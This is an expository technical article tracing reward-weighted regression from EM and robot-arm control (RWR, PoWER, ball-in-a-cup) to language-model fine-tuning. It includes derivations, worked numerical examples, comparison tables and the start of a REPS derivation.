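# How reward-weighted regression travelled from robot learning to language model fine-tuning

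## The update that both fields use

Reward-weighted regression (RWR) is a method of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical scores. The program repeatedly attempts a task, a formula gives higher-scoring attempts more weight, and ordinary supervised training then fits the program to the weighted attempts as if they were examples from a teacher. Dayan and Hinton worked out the theory in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* (1997). Peters and Schaal named the method and used it to train simulated robot arms in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (2007). Much of the fine-tuning of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, now follows the same steps, often under another name.

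Peters and Kober (2009) call the idea "reward-weighted imitation". They based it on the observation that people tend to improve a movement by copying their successful attempts more strongly than their failed ones.

### Policies and returns

A policy, written π(a|s), is a probability distribution over actions a given a situation s, which the literature calls a state. For Peters and Schaal's robot arms, the state contains the joint angles, the joint velocities and the hand's target acceleration, and the action is a set of motor commands. Their policy computes a command from the state and adds random noise. Without the noise, it would always produce the same command in a given state, and there would be no different actions to compare.

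Each action receives a reward, which is a single number. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, and its return is the total reward. Murphy's book-length survey, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), defines the aim as finding the policy with the highest expected return.

A return of ten points may be excellent from a bad starting position but poor from a good one, so researchers compare two averages. The value V(s) is the expected return from following the policy from state s onward, and Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The difference, Q(s,a) − V(s), is the advantage, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state.

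### A language model as a policy

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The product of the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer y to a prompt x is π(y|x). The model is therefore already a policy before reinforcement learning starts, and Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) treated it as one in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They only had to add a reward r(x,y), so they trained a second model to predict which answers people would prefer and used its output as the reward. This method is now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

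*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) describes two ways to define an action, as a whole completion or as a single token. At the completion level, the prompt is the state and the whole answer is one action, so the task ends after a single step. At the token level, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) explains that the next state is then the old text with the new token appended, so the environment adds no randomness, and that every token receives a reward of zero except the last, which receives the reward for the whole answer. Most classical RLHF treats the entire response as a single action, according to *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025).

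In weighted refitting, weighting a whole answer is equivalent to weighting each of its tokens equally. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a weight of 3 on the answer is a weight of 3 on each token. The two approaches differ only when tokens in the same answer get different weights.

Peters and Schaal also had a one-step problem, since each motor command was rewarded immediately. The mathematics of the simplest case is therefore the same for a robot arm and a chatbot, but the supply of samples differs. Peters and Schaal trained a simulated seven-joint arm for about six hours in real time, while Ziegler and colleagues used two million pairs of prompt and answer.

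### Some statistics

Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a model to examples, chooses the parameters that make the examples most probable. For a policy, this means maximising the sum of log π(a_i|s_i) over the examples. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of a language model on good answers does this. The weighted version multiplies each term by a weight w_i, so a weight of 3 has the same effect as including the example three times. If the policy is a bell curve centred on a linear function of the state, as it was for Peters and Schaal, the solution is weighted least squares, which is why the name includes "regression".

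The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) )

The KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms, and it is zero when p and q are the same. The order of p and q matters. If q gives zero probability to an outcome that has positive probability under p, KL(p‖q) is infinite, while KL(q‖p) may be small. Murphy explains why the difference in parameters is not an adequate measure of how much two distributions differ. Moving the mean of a normal distribution by one unit produces a divergence of 0.5 nats if the standard deviation is 1, but only 0.005 nats if it is 10, and hardly anyone would notice the smaller change in the behaviour.

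Learning is on-policy when the samples come from the current policy and off-policy when they come from another policy or an older version. Importance weights correct for this difference. A sample's weight is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it, so an action that the current policy takes twice as often as the old one counts double. Peters and Kober used these weights to reuse old robot trials, and discarded trials with very small weights because the correction was otherwise fragile.

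Expectation-maximisation (EM) is an older statistical method that alternates two steps. The E-step computes a target distribution, and the M-step fits the model to it by maximum likelihood. *Weighted Maximum Likelihood for Controller Tuning* (2022) shows how to turn a problem about rewards into a statistical one. Suppose that each rollout either succeeds or fails, and that a higher reward makes success more probable. The E-step uses Bayes' rule to find the probability of each rollout given success. This is the rollout's old probability times its chance of success, rescaled so that the total is one, which amounts to weighting by reward. The M-step then refits the policy to the weighted rollouts.

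### A gradient step and a refit

The main alternative is to follow the gradient. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the basic rule, REINFORCE. After an action a with reward r, the parameters θ change by

Δθ = α (r − b) ∇ log π(a|s)

The gradient on the right is the direction in parameter space that makes the action just taken more probable. The baseline b is a typical reward, and the update makes an action more probable if its reward is above b and less probable if it is below. The learning rate α sets the size of the step. Williams proved that the average of these changes points along the gradient of the expected reward if b does not depend on the action.

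This gives the direction of the update but not the step size. Peters and Kober call the learning rate a major drawback because performance depends on it and it is hard to tune on a robot. The direction is also valid only for the policy that produced the samples, so a batch can be used for only about one step. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) tried taking many steps on each batch in seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Without a safeguard, the average score was −0.39, worse than random. Their algorithm, PPO, multiplies each advantage by the importance weight of the new policy against the old and removes the incentive to push that weight outside a band such as 0.8 to 1.2. This raised the average to 0.82. Ziegler and colleagues used PPO for language models.

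Reward-weighted regression goes about it differently. Write π_old for the policy that produced the samples:

1. Sample actions from π_old and observe their rewards.
2. Give each sample a positive weight w_i that grows with its reward.
3. Choose π_new to maximise Σ w_i log π(a_i|s_i).

If the policy is flexible enough to represent any distribution, step 3 has an exact answer: multiply each old probability by its weight and rescale. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, derive it for weights equal to the expected return, where it reads π_new = π_old · Q / V. The most common choice today is exponential weighting,

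π_new(a|s) = π_old(a|s) · exp( r(s,a) / η ) / Z(s)

where η is the temperature, with lower values favouring high reward more sharply, and Z(s) is the normalising constant that makes the probabilities in each state add up to one. Symbols vary. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, write β for η, and *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization* (2025) multiplies the reward by a "temperature" τ that is really 1/η, so there a higher value is sharper.

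Peters and Kober derive both the policy gradient and the weighted refit from a single lower bound on the expected return. The slope of the bound at π_old is the policy gradient, and maximizing the bound gives the refit. A weighted refit that stopped after one small step would be a REINFORCE step with the weight in place of r − b. The refit can continue to the maximum because its weights are never negative. With a negative weight there would be no maximum, since the log-probability of a bad action can fall without limit. The drawback is that failed actions only get a small weight, and never push the policy away.

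Nobody can compute the maximum in closed form for a large neural network, so step 3 becomes a series of gradient steps and needs a learning rate after all. In a review of these methods, the German organisation appliedAI remarks that implementations of the two approaches often differ only in the loss function. The approaches still differ in their guarantees. Dayan and Hinton showed that, under certain conditions, the refit raises the mean return even when it changes the parameters greatly.

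### Three answers to one prompt

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a prompt, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. Its mean reward is 0.5. Weighting by reward multiplies each answer's probability by its reward, which gives 0, 0.3 and 0.2, then divides by their total, 0.5. The new probabilities are 0, 0.6 and 0.4, and the mean reward rises to 1.4. The other rules work in the same way. The last column gives KL(π_new‖π_old), which measures how far the policy has moved.

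| Weight | New probabilities | Mean reward | Distance (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (old policy) | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Reward | 0, 0.60, 0.40 | 1.40 | 0.97 |
| exp(reward/η), η = 1 | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| exp(reward/η), η = 0.5 | 0.07, 0.27, 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 1 if reward is at least 1, else 0 | 0, 0.75, 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.92 |
| Reward + 10 | 0.57, 0.31, 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.002 |

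Filtered behaviour cloning keeps or discards whole answers. It weights all the kept answers equally, however good they are, so the middle answer stays three times as probable as the best one. A second round with the same threshold changes nothing. Repeated rounds of exponential weighting do accumulate, because the exponents add, so two rounds at η = 1 give exactly the same result as one round at η = 0.5. Exponential weighting also gives the highest average reward for a given KL divergence from the original distribution. At 0.97 nats, it reaches about 1.54, compared with 1.40 for weighting by reward.

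A policy-gradient step on the same problem instead adjusts a score for each answer, where the answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. The gradient for each score is the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the mean, giving −0.3, 0.15 and 0.15. The best answer's score rises no more than the middle one's because the best answer is a third as probable. A learning rate of 1 raises the mean reward to 0.64 and a rate of 10 raises it to 1.23, but in both cases the middle answer is still three times as probable as the best. Policy-gradient methods overcome this by sampling again and recomputing the gradient. Exponential weighting at η = 1 adds 0, 1 and 2 to the same scores, however rare the answers are.

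Adding 10 to every reward leaves the task unchanged, but weighting by reward then barely moves the policy, because weights of 10, 11 and 12 are nearly equal. The algebra of Štrupl and colleagues implies that the gain from one such step is the variance of the reward divided by its mean, which falls from 0.45/0.5 to 0.45/10.5 after the shift. Weighting by reward requires positive rewards, so in practice someone has to pick a constant to add, and that constant acts as a hidden learning rate. Adding 10 does not affect exponential weighting, because the factor exp(10/η) appears in every weight and cancels when the weights are divided by Z. Exponential weighting does depend on the scale of the rewards, since doubling them all has the same effect as halving η, whereas doubling does not change the result of weighting by plain reward.

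Exponential weights can also favour an action that is worse on average when rewards are random. Peters and Schaal required only that a transformation of the reward be positive, increasing and of fixed total area, and assumed that the best policy would stay the same. Štrupl and colleagues showed that it can change. Suppose one action always earns 1 and another earns 0 or 1.8 with equal chance. The safe action earns more on average, 1 against 0.9, but at η = 1 its weight is 2.7 and the gamble's average weight is 3.5, so the refit moves towards the gamble. This does not happen in the three-answer problem, because each answer has a fixed reward.

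The table also assumes unlimited samples. With ten draws from the old policy, there is a 35% chance that the best answer never appears, and weighting cannot favour an answer the model did not sample. Even when the draws split six, three and one, a few of them carry most of the weight. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 5.6 at η = 1 and 2.2 at η = 0.5, so a lower temperature offers a larger potential gain but relies on fewer samples. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) raises this objection to exponential weights in general, though its own method includes them as an option, and there the reduced sample size caused no problem on the benchmarks. Peng and colleagues cap the largest weights because extreme ones can make the gradients explode.

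### The algorithms to come

The main algorithms differ in the weight and in the policy it multiplies. In the early robot work, that policy is π_old, which changes every round, so many small changes can add up to a large one. Several language model methods instead use a fixed reference model π_ref, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

| Algorithm | Year | Weight | What the policy stays close to |
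|---|---|---|---|
| EM for reinforcement learning | 1997 | Reward, made positive | π_old, with no set limit |
| Reward-weighted regression (RWR) | 2007 | Exponential of the reward, with η adapted during learning | π_old, with no set limit |
| PoWER (policy learning by weighting exploration with the returns) | 2008–09 | Return from each step onward | π_old, with no set limit |
| Relative entropy policy search (REPS) | 2010 | exp(advantage/η), with η computed from a bound ε | The states and actions in the old samples, within ε |
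| Maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO) | 2018 | exp(Q/η), with η computed from a bound ε | π_old, within ε |
| Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) | 2019 | exp(advantage/η), with η fixed and large weights capped | The mixture of past policies that filled the data store |
| Filtered fine-tuning of language models | 2020s | 1 or 0 | The model that wrote the answers, with no set limit |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | 2023 | exp(reward/η) in the target policy, fitted from pairs of answers | π_ref |
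| Advantage-induced policy alignment (APA) | 2023 | exp(advantage/η) in the target policy, fitted by squared error | π_ref |

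## Reward-weighted regression and PoWER on robot arms

### The relative payoff procedure

In 1989 Hinton described a way to train a neural network whose connections are random switches. Each switch has its own probability of closing, and a signal crosses a connection only if its switch is closed. On each trial, the program sets all the switches at random, runs the network and records a reward of zero or more. After many trials, it changes each switch's probability to the share of the total reward that came from trials in which that switch was closed. Suppose a switch with a probability of 0.5 closes in 50 of 100 trials. If those 50 trials earn 30 of the 40 total points, its probability rises to 0.75.

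Hinton called this the relative payoff procedure. It has no learning rate and can change a probability by a large amount in one update. Hinton also noticed that it describes selection in a simple genetic algorithm, where survivors have a reward of one and the rest have zero. A version that changes each probability slightly after every trial follows, on average, the gradient of the expected reward. Hinton had no proof that the large updates lead to improvement, but found that they always worked in practice.

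Dayan and Hinton found the conditions for a proof in 1997 by treating each update as one round of EM. The argument is easiest to follow when there is only one state and every action a has a fixed positive reward r(a). The old policy's mean reward is J(π_old) = Σ π_old(a) r(a), and the E-step computes the target distribution

q(a) = π_old(a) r(a) / J(π_old)

which is the share of the total reward that action a brings in. Now take the logarithm of the new policy's mean reward, and multiply and divide each term by q(a):

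log J(π_new) = log Σ q(a) · [ π_new(a) r(a) / q(a) ]

The right-hand side is the logarithm of an average, with q as the weights. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, because the curve of the logarithm bends downwards. (The average of 1 and 4 is 2.5, whose logarithm is 0.92, while the logarithms of 1 and 4 average 0.69.) So

log J(π_new) ≥ Σ q(a) log [ π_new(a) r(a) / q(a) ]

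Putting in the definition of q cancels r(a) and leaves

log J(π_new) ≥ log J(π_old) + Σ q(a) log [ π_new(a) / π_old(a) ]

If the policy does not change, the last sum is zero and the two sides are equal. The M-step chooses the π_new that makes the sum as large as possible. Since keeping the old policy gives zero, the maximum cannot be negative, so the mean reward cannot fall. This holds however far the parameters move, so the large jumps are safe. The M-step does not have to reach the maximum, because any new policy that makes the sum positive raises the mean reward. This matters for neural networks, where the M-step is only a series of gradient steps.

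For the model with three possible answers and a mean reward of 0.5, the lower bound after one round of weighting by reward is 1.32, and the true value is 1.40.

The guarantee holds only if rewards are positive, since otherwise q is not a probability distribution. Adding a constant to every reward slows the improvement, as it did in the three-answer problem. The proof also sums over all actions with their true probabilities, which assumes a very large batch of trials. In a small batch, a useful switch might by chance be open in every rewarded trial. Its probability of being closed would then drop to zero, and it could never close again.

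The updates can also converge to a local optimum. For example, two switches might earn a reward of 3 when both are closed, 2 when both are open and 0 otherwise. If each closes independently with probability 0.3, both are open 49% of the time and both are closed only 9% of the time. Most of the reward therefore comes from open switches, so the first update lowers both closing probabilities to 0.22. The mean reward rises from 1.25 to 1.37, consistent with the proof, and further updates move it towards 2 but never to 3.

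### From hand movements to motor commands

Ten years later, Peters and Schaal applied this method to controlling robot arms. People describe a robot's task by where the hand should go, but the motors turn the joints. A standard formula converts the desired hand movement into commands for the joints. It allows an arm to move compliantly, which makes it less dangerous to people nearby, but it requires accurate figures for the arm's masses, forces and geometry, and small errors can make the whole arm unstable. Peters and Schaal wanted to learn the conversion from data, without those figures.

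An arm with seven joints can produce the same hand acceleration in infinitely many ways, and the reward determines which is best. It penalises the squared difference between the command and a default command that holds the arm up against gravity and pulls it towards a resting posture. Producing the requested acceleration is a constraint, separate from the reward. The training data satisfy it automatically because Peters and Schaal recorded the hand's measured acceleration as the requested one.

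They ruled out the usual ways of improving such a policy. Gradient methods were too slow for an arm that has to learn while it moves. Random search, such as simulated annealing or a genetic algorithm, can jump to an arbitrary solution that is unsafe to run on a physical robot. A weighted refit can also take a large step, but for any one situation the new command is a weighted average of commands the arm has already tried, so it stays within their range.

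Averaging can also fail, because two commands that produce the right acceleration in two different postures may have an average that produces the wrong one in either. Peters and Schaal therefore divided the arm's positions and velocities into small regions. Within a region the hand's acceleration is almost a linear function of the command, so the average of several correct commands is also correct. To find the regions, they first used ordinary supervised learning to train a model that predicts the hand's acceleration from the command. They then trained one linear controller per region. The shared reward kept neighbouring controllers from learning conflicting solutions.

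### The weighted least-squares solution

Each controller learns from n samples of a situation, a command and a reward. The reward has to be positive, so a function u first transforms it. The E-step then gives sample i the weight

q(i) = u(r_i) / Σ u(r_j)

The old policy's probabilities do not appear here because the samples already occur in proportion to them. The M-step maximises Σ q(i) log π(a_i|s_i). The policy is a bell curve with variance σ² around the command φ(s)ᵀθ, where φ(s) is a list of features of the situation, so log π(a|s) is −‖a − φ(s)ᵀθ‖² / 2σ² plus a term that does not contain θ. Maximising the weighted sum therefore means minimising the weighted squared error, which has an exact solution:

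θ_new = (ΦᵀWΦ)⁻¹ ΦᵀWY

Φ contains the features of all the samples, one row each, Y contains the commands, and W has the weights on its diagonal.

The refit also updates the noise. The new σ² is the weighted average of the squared distances between the commands and the new centre. Suppose that in one situation the arm tried commands of 1, 2 and 4, with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The new centre is 2.4 and the new variance is 1.24. As the best commands get closer together, the arm explores less, without a hand-written schedule. Exploration can also end too early, because if a single command takes nearly all the weight, the variance drops almost to zero after one update. Nothing in RWR prevents this. REPS, three years later, limited how far one update could go.

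### A temperature learned from the data

Dayan and Hinton had pointed out that the choice of transformation has a large effect on speed, and Peters and Schaal made it part of what the algorithm learns. Their function is

u(r) = τ exp(−τ r), for r > 0

where τ is 1/η in the notation used here. As printed, u falls as r rises, although the text around it calls r a reward and says that better rewards should have larger values of u. The formula only makes sense if r is a cost. Their worked example fits that reading, since the exponent there is a quadratic penalty multiplied by −τ.

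The lower bound contains τ as well as θ, so the M-step can maximise over both. The part that depends on τ is log τ − τ · (weighted average cost), and setting its slope to zero gives

η_new = Σ u(r_i) r_i / Σ u(r_i)

The new temperature η is the weighted average cost of the samples. For three samples with costs of 1, 2 and 3 and a starting η of 2, the first update gives 1.68, and repeated updates on the same samples bring η to about 1.61. As the arm improves and its costs fall, η falls too, so slightly better commands still get noticeably larger weights. With a fixed η, the weights would eventually become nearly equal.

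This rule fixes one drawback of exponential weights, their dependence on the scale of the reward. If every cost doubles, η doubles too and the weights stay the same. But adding a constant to every cost now changes the weights, a problem that exponential weights had removed. With costs of 101, 102 and 103, η settles near 102 and the three weights differ by only one or two per cent. The rule therefore works well when a perfect action has zero cost, as in Peters and Schaal's problem, and poorly when even the best action has a high cost.

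Transforming the reward also means the proof no longer guarantees that the original cost goes down. The bound now applies to the transformed reward, and the transformation changes every round, so a rise in that reward may come from a better policy or merely from a new τ.

In a toy problem with one state variable, one action variable and a linear policy, the adaptive temperature made learning four times as fast as a fixed one did and helped avoid local optima.

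The main tests were on two simulated arms, one with three joints moving in a plane and one modelled on a seven-joint SARCOS arm. Both began with "motor babbling", random movements from point to point under a simple controller, which supplied the first data. The learned controller then replaced the simple one, and noise in its commands allowed it to explore. After about two hours of training in real time, the three-joint arm could trace a figure of eight accurately, with motor commands almost identical to those from the exact formula. The seven-joint arm took about six hours. Its hand followed the path almost as well, but its joint commands were further from the optimum. Peters and Schaal thought this arm needed more training and more careful tuning of the regions. They compared the arms with the exact formula but not with any other learning algorithm. Work on the physical SARCOS arm was still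 in progress.

Two years later, Peters and Kober had RWR running on a physical arm, a seven-joint Mitsubishi PA-10. The policy set the joint velocities directly, which leaves out the masses and forces that make the original problem hard, and the weight was exp(−cost). They trained the predictive model beforehand on small movements around the resting posture, but the controllers learned only while the arm was tracing its first figure of eight, with exploration noise too small to see. The model started with seven regions and added five during the tracing. The arm followed the path about as well as with the exact formula, though some of this accuracy came from a strong correction towards the desired path, which made up for errors early on.

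### Noise in the parameters

In operational space control, the robot receives a reward for every command, but swinging a pendulum upright or catching a ball takes seconds, and the outcome is known only at the end. According to Štrupl and colleagues, Wierstra and colleagues extended RWR to whole rollouts in 2008, and Kober and Peters later did so independently.

The extension replaces the action in the lower bound with a rollout, and the action's reward with the return. The probability of a rollout is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the state transition probabilities. The transition probabilities do not depend on θ, so they drop out when the M-step maximises over θ, and the robot needs no model of its environment. A refinement weights each action by the return from that step onwards instead of the whole return, since an action cannot affect earlier rewards. The result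 is episodic RWR, a weighted regression over every step of every rollout.

Episodic RWR ran into trouble on a real robot because, like most earlier methods, it adds fresh random noise to the command at every time step. Kober and Peters's *Policy Search for Motor Primitives in Robotics* (2008) listed the consequences. The updates become more erratic the longer the movement lasts. The arm is too heavy to follow commands that change direction many times a second, so the perturbations average out before they have much effect on the movement. Trying to follow them strains the motors and joints and can damage the machine. Their longer paper of the same title (2010) adds that the effects can also accumulate and carry the arm into states it has never visited, which may be dangerous. Methods with this kind of noise were all too fragile to learn ball-in-a-cup on the real robot.

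PoWER puts the noise in the parameters instead:

a = (θ + ε)ᵀ φ(s,t)

Kober and Peters took the idea of adding random noise, ε, to a policy's parameters from Rückstieß and colleagues. How much this helps depends on what the parameters control, which for these robots was a motor primitive. This is a set of equations in which each joint behaves as if a damped spring were pulling it to a goal position, while an extra force shapes its path. The force is a sum of overlapping bumps in time, and each parameter sets the height of one bump. The force fades out towards the end, so the joint always comes to rest at the goal. A small change to a parameter makes one stretch of the movement slightly faster or slower, which the arm can follow easily. Kober and Peters add that it can help to keep ε fixed for a whole rollout, or to let it drift slowly.

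Repeating the M-step for this policy gives, in the simplified form that they used for motor primitives,

θ_new = θ_old + Σ ε_t Q_t / Σ Q_t

where Q_t is the return from step t onwards and the sums run over all steps and rollouts. The parameters move by the weighted average of the perturbations. Suppose that three rollouts shifted one parameter by +1, −1 and +0.5 and earned 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5. The parameter moves by (0.9 − 0.1 + 0.25) / 1.5 = 0.7. There is no learning rate. A similar average of the squared perturbations sets the size of the noise for the next round, so exploration shrinks as the good rollouts come to resemble each other.

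In this example, even the worst rollout pulled the parameter slightly in its own direction. One such rollout does no harm, but many together can outweigh a few good ones. Poor rollouts would accumulate in PoWER because it reuses old rollouts with importance weights. Kober and Peters kept only the best rollouts, roughly as many as there are parameters, a simple fix that worked well in practice. PoWER as they ran it therefore combines weighting with filtering. When luck strongly affects the outcome, this filtering also favours lucky rollouts, whose scores the robot might not match by repeating the same movement.

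### The comparison with other methods

The 2010 article contains six sets of experiments with PoWER:

| Task | Parameters to learn | Degrees of freedom | Rollouts | Where | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a point | 10 | 1 | 4,400 | Simulation | Finite differences, policy gradient, natural actor-critic, episodic RWR |
| Driving a car out of a valley | 2 | 1 | 80 | Simulation | Finite differences, a value-based method |
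| Hitting a target with a hanging ball | 6 | 1 | 200 | Simulation | Finite differences |
| Swinging a pendulum upright | 10 | 1 | 200 and 100 | Simulation and robot | Finite differences, policy gradient, natural actor-critic, episodic RWR |
| Dropping a ball on a string into a cup | 10 | 2 | 200 | Simulation | Natural actor-critic |
| Ball-in-a-cup | 217 | 7 | 100 | Robot | None |

The evidence against RWR comes from the reaching task, which Peters and Kober had also reported in 2009. A single joint had to move from 0 to 1 in a fixed time with as little acceleration as possible, and in a second version it also had to pass through a point on the way. Kober and Peters tuned every method by hand and averaged 20 runs of each. Episodic RWR did worst of the five methods in both versions. Finite differences, which estimates the gradient by trying small changes to the parameters, got stuck on a plateau.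 The ordinary policy gradient and the natural actor-critic, a policy gradient that measures step size by the change in behaviour, reached the same good solution. PoWER was faster and found a slightly better one. Kober and Peters concluded that RWR does not generalise well from immediate rewards to whole rollouts.

The noise was plausibly to blame, but this benchmark does not isolate its effect, because PoWER also reused old rollouts. The other methods started each update with a new batch, typically of 20 rollouts for RWR and the two policy gradient methods. Testing RWR with the same reuse, or PoWER without it, would have shown how much each change contributed.

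The pendulum results are less one-sided. The motor was too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so the arm first had to swing it the other way. Learning started from a human demonstration. PoWER again performed best, and in simulation it overtook the other methods after about 50 rollouts. On the real robot, where Kober and Peters averaged only three runs, every method's progress was noisier, but episodic RWR did better than it had in simulation. They suspected that sensor noise partly hides the effect of perturbing individual actions, which would help explain PoWER's early lead on the real robot.

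In the hanging-ball task, Kober and Peters needed more trials to tune the learning rate for finite differences than to find a good starting movement. PoWER didn't require this tuning because it has no learning rate.

### Ball-in-a-cup

In the children's game ball-in-a-cup, a ball hangs on a string from a small cup, and the player jerks the ball upwards and catches it in the cup. Kober and Peters fixed the cup to the end of a Barrett WAM, a robot arm with seven joints, and used a 40-centimetre string. The ball is so sensitive to the cup's movement that a slight change early on can alter the outcome.

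The robot learned the game as children usually do, by demonstration and then practice. While the motors only cancelled gravity, a person moved the arm by hand through one successful catch lasting about three seconds. The program recorded the joint movements and fitted a motor primitive with 31 parameters to each joint, for 217 parameters in all. Language model developers later adopted the same sequence, training first on human answers and then with a reward.

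The robot reproduced the movement quite accurately, and the ball missed the cup by several centimetres. More demonstrations did not improve matters, presumably because averaging slightly different throws does not give a good throw. From there the robot had to improve by trial and error, with a pair of cameras tracking the ball to compute the reward. At the moment t_c when the ball passed the level of the cup's rim on its way down, the robot received

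r(t_c) = exp( −α [ (x_c − x_b)² + (y_c − y_b)² ] )

and it received zero at every other time. The brackets contain the squared horizontal distance between the centre of the cup and the ball, and α was 100. A ball falling into the exact centre earned 1. If the distances are in metres, a miss of 5 centimetres earned 0.78 and a miss of 20 centimetres only 0.02. The exponential keeps the reward positive, as the lower bound requires, and makes it smooth, so that a near miss counts for more than a wide one. A reward of one for a catch and zero for a miss would have told the robot nothing until its first catch.

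Kober and Peters required the ball to be on its way down because the robot could otherwise have learned to hit the bottom of the cup with it. The ball would then be directly under the centre, with a horizontal distance near zero and a reward close to the maximum, yet the movement would be nothing like a catch. Small changes to that movement would only lower the reward, so the robot would have kept repeating it. They met a similar problem in the simulated task of dropping a ball into a cup, where a reward based on a single distance often produced a movement that hit the cup from the side. For that task, they added up the ball's closest distances to the top, centre and bottom of the cup.

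Closing the loophole made the demonstration more important. A ball that never rises above the rim cannot fall past it, so a robot that started with a weak throw would have received zero reward every time and had no differences to learn from. The robot therefore needed 31 parameters per joint, because with fewer the copied movement was too crude to get the ball above the rim. Learning took about as long with three times as many.

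The robot's progress was uneven. After 15 rollouts the ball was coming closer to the cup, and after 25 it was flying too far. At rollout 45 it hit the near rim, and at 60 the far rim. The robot first caught the ball after 42 to 45 rollouts, succeeded regularly after about 75, and caught it in every trial after 100. By then the exploration noise had shrunk to almost nothing. The learning curve is an average over 20 runs. In the experimenters' experience, nine-year-olds make their first catch after about 35 attempts but never become as consistent. They call the comparison contrived, since a robot can repeat a movement exactly and a child probably adapts faster when something changes.

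PoWER could learn 217 parameters in only a hundred rollouts because the demonstration let it search only near a throw that almost worked. The experiment did not compare PoWER with another learning method, so it shows that PoWER can learn the task from such a start but not how much of the speed is due to its update rule. Kober and Peters also found that they could not transfer any of their policies from a simulator to the real system without changes, even though the simulator's immediate errors were smaller than the measurement noise.

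### When the method reaches the best policy

Dayan and Hinton's bound shows that the mean reward never falls, but not that it reaches the optimum. Štrupl and colleagues proved in 2021 that it does for policies that can represent any distribution. The refit multiplies each action's probability by Q/V, and V is the same for all actions in a state, so the odds of action a against action b change by a factor of Q(a)/Q(b) each round. The proof first shows that the values never fall between rounds and are bounded by a ceiling set by the largest reward, so they converge. From some round onwards, the odds of any clearly inferior action against the best one are therefore multiplied by a factor below one each round, and its probability shrinks geometrically towards zero. In the limit, the policy takes only the actions that are best according to its own values, and any policy with that property is optimal.

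With a finite number of states and actions, the remaining error shrinks by at least a constant factor per round in the long run, and Štrupl and colleagues give an example in which it shrinks no faster than that. With continuous actions, convergence can be slower. The proof also shows why adding a constant to the rewards slows learning. If two actions are worth 1 and 2, the odds of choosing the worse one halve every round. If both values are raised by 10, the odds are multiplied by 11/12 each round, so halving them takes eight rounds. Štrupl and colleagues also ran the exact update on a small maze of four rooms, from 100 random starting policies, and it converged smoothly to the best route.

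The flexible policy avoids the trap in the two-switch problem, which exists because each switch has its own probability, independent of the other. The flexible policy instead has a separate probability for each of the four combinations. The odds of both switches being closed rather than both open start at 9 to 49 and grow by half every round, so after five rounds the better combination, both closed, is more likely than both open.

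The other assumptions are strict too. Every action must start with a positive probability, because the update multiplies probabilities and cannot raise one from zero. Rewards must be positive and may only be rescaled or shifted, which excludes Peters and Schaal's learned exponential. The states and actions must come from closed and bounded sets, and the update must use the true values Q and V instead of estimates from samples. None of the robot experiments met all of these conditions. The arms' policies had a limited number of parameters and were learned from small samples. Štrupl and colleagues expect policies of limited flexibility to converge to a local optimum at best. Consistent with this, Kober and Peters had advised choosing a starting movement with no poor optimum between it and the desired movement.

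## REPS and the limit on how far a policy may move

A weighted refit can change a policy greatly in one update, and with a small batch of rollouts, much of that change is due to chance. In *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010) set out to limit the change. Every improved policy has to give up some old behaviour, but they argued that a policy chosen purely for its return gives up too much. Suppose a robot has been in some position twice and made a bad move both times. A policy chosen for return alone then avoids that position, even if there is a good move there that the robot never tried. Similarly, if the robot always repeats the best action seen so far, its reward rises quickly and then stalls because it has stopped exploring.

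Their algorithm, REPS, maximises the expected reward under a constraint: the KL divergence of the new behaviour from the observed data must not exceed a number ε. ("Relative entropy" is another name for the KL divergence.)

### From the limit to the weights

With only one state, the problem is to maximise Σ π(a) r(a) subject to KL(π‖π_old) ≤ ε and Σ π(a) = 1. The standard technique, Lagrange multipliers, puts a price on each constraint and adds it to the objective:

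L = Σ π(a) r(a) + η [ ε − Σ π(a) log( π(a) / π_old(a) ) ] + λ [ 1 − Σ π(a) ]

Here η is the price of one nat of divergence, in units of reward. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(a) is zero:

r(a) − η log( π(a) / π_old(a) ) − η − λ = 0

Solving for π(a), and choosing λ so that the probabilities add up to one, gives

π_new(a) = π_old(a) · exp( r(a) / η ) / Z

This is the exponential weighting that Peters and Schaal had picked as a convenient way to make rewards positive. In REPS, it is the exact solution to a constrained problem, and the temperature is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier.

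Substituting the solution back into L leaves a function of η alone, the dual function:

g(η) = ηε + η log Σ π_old(a) exp( r(a) / η )

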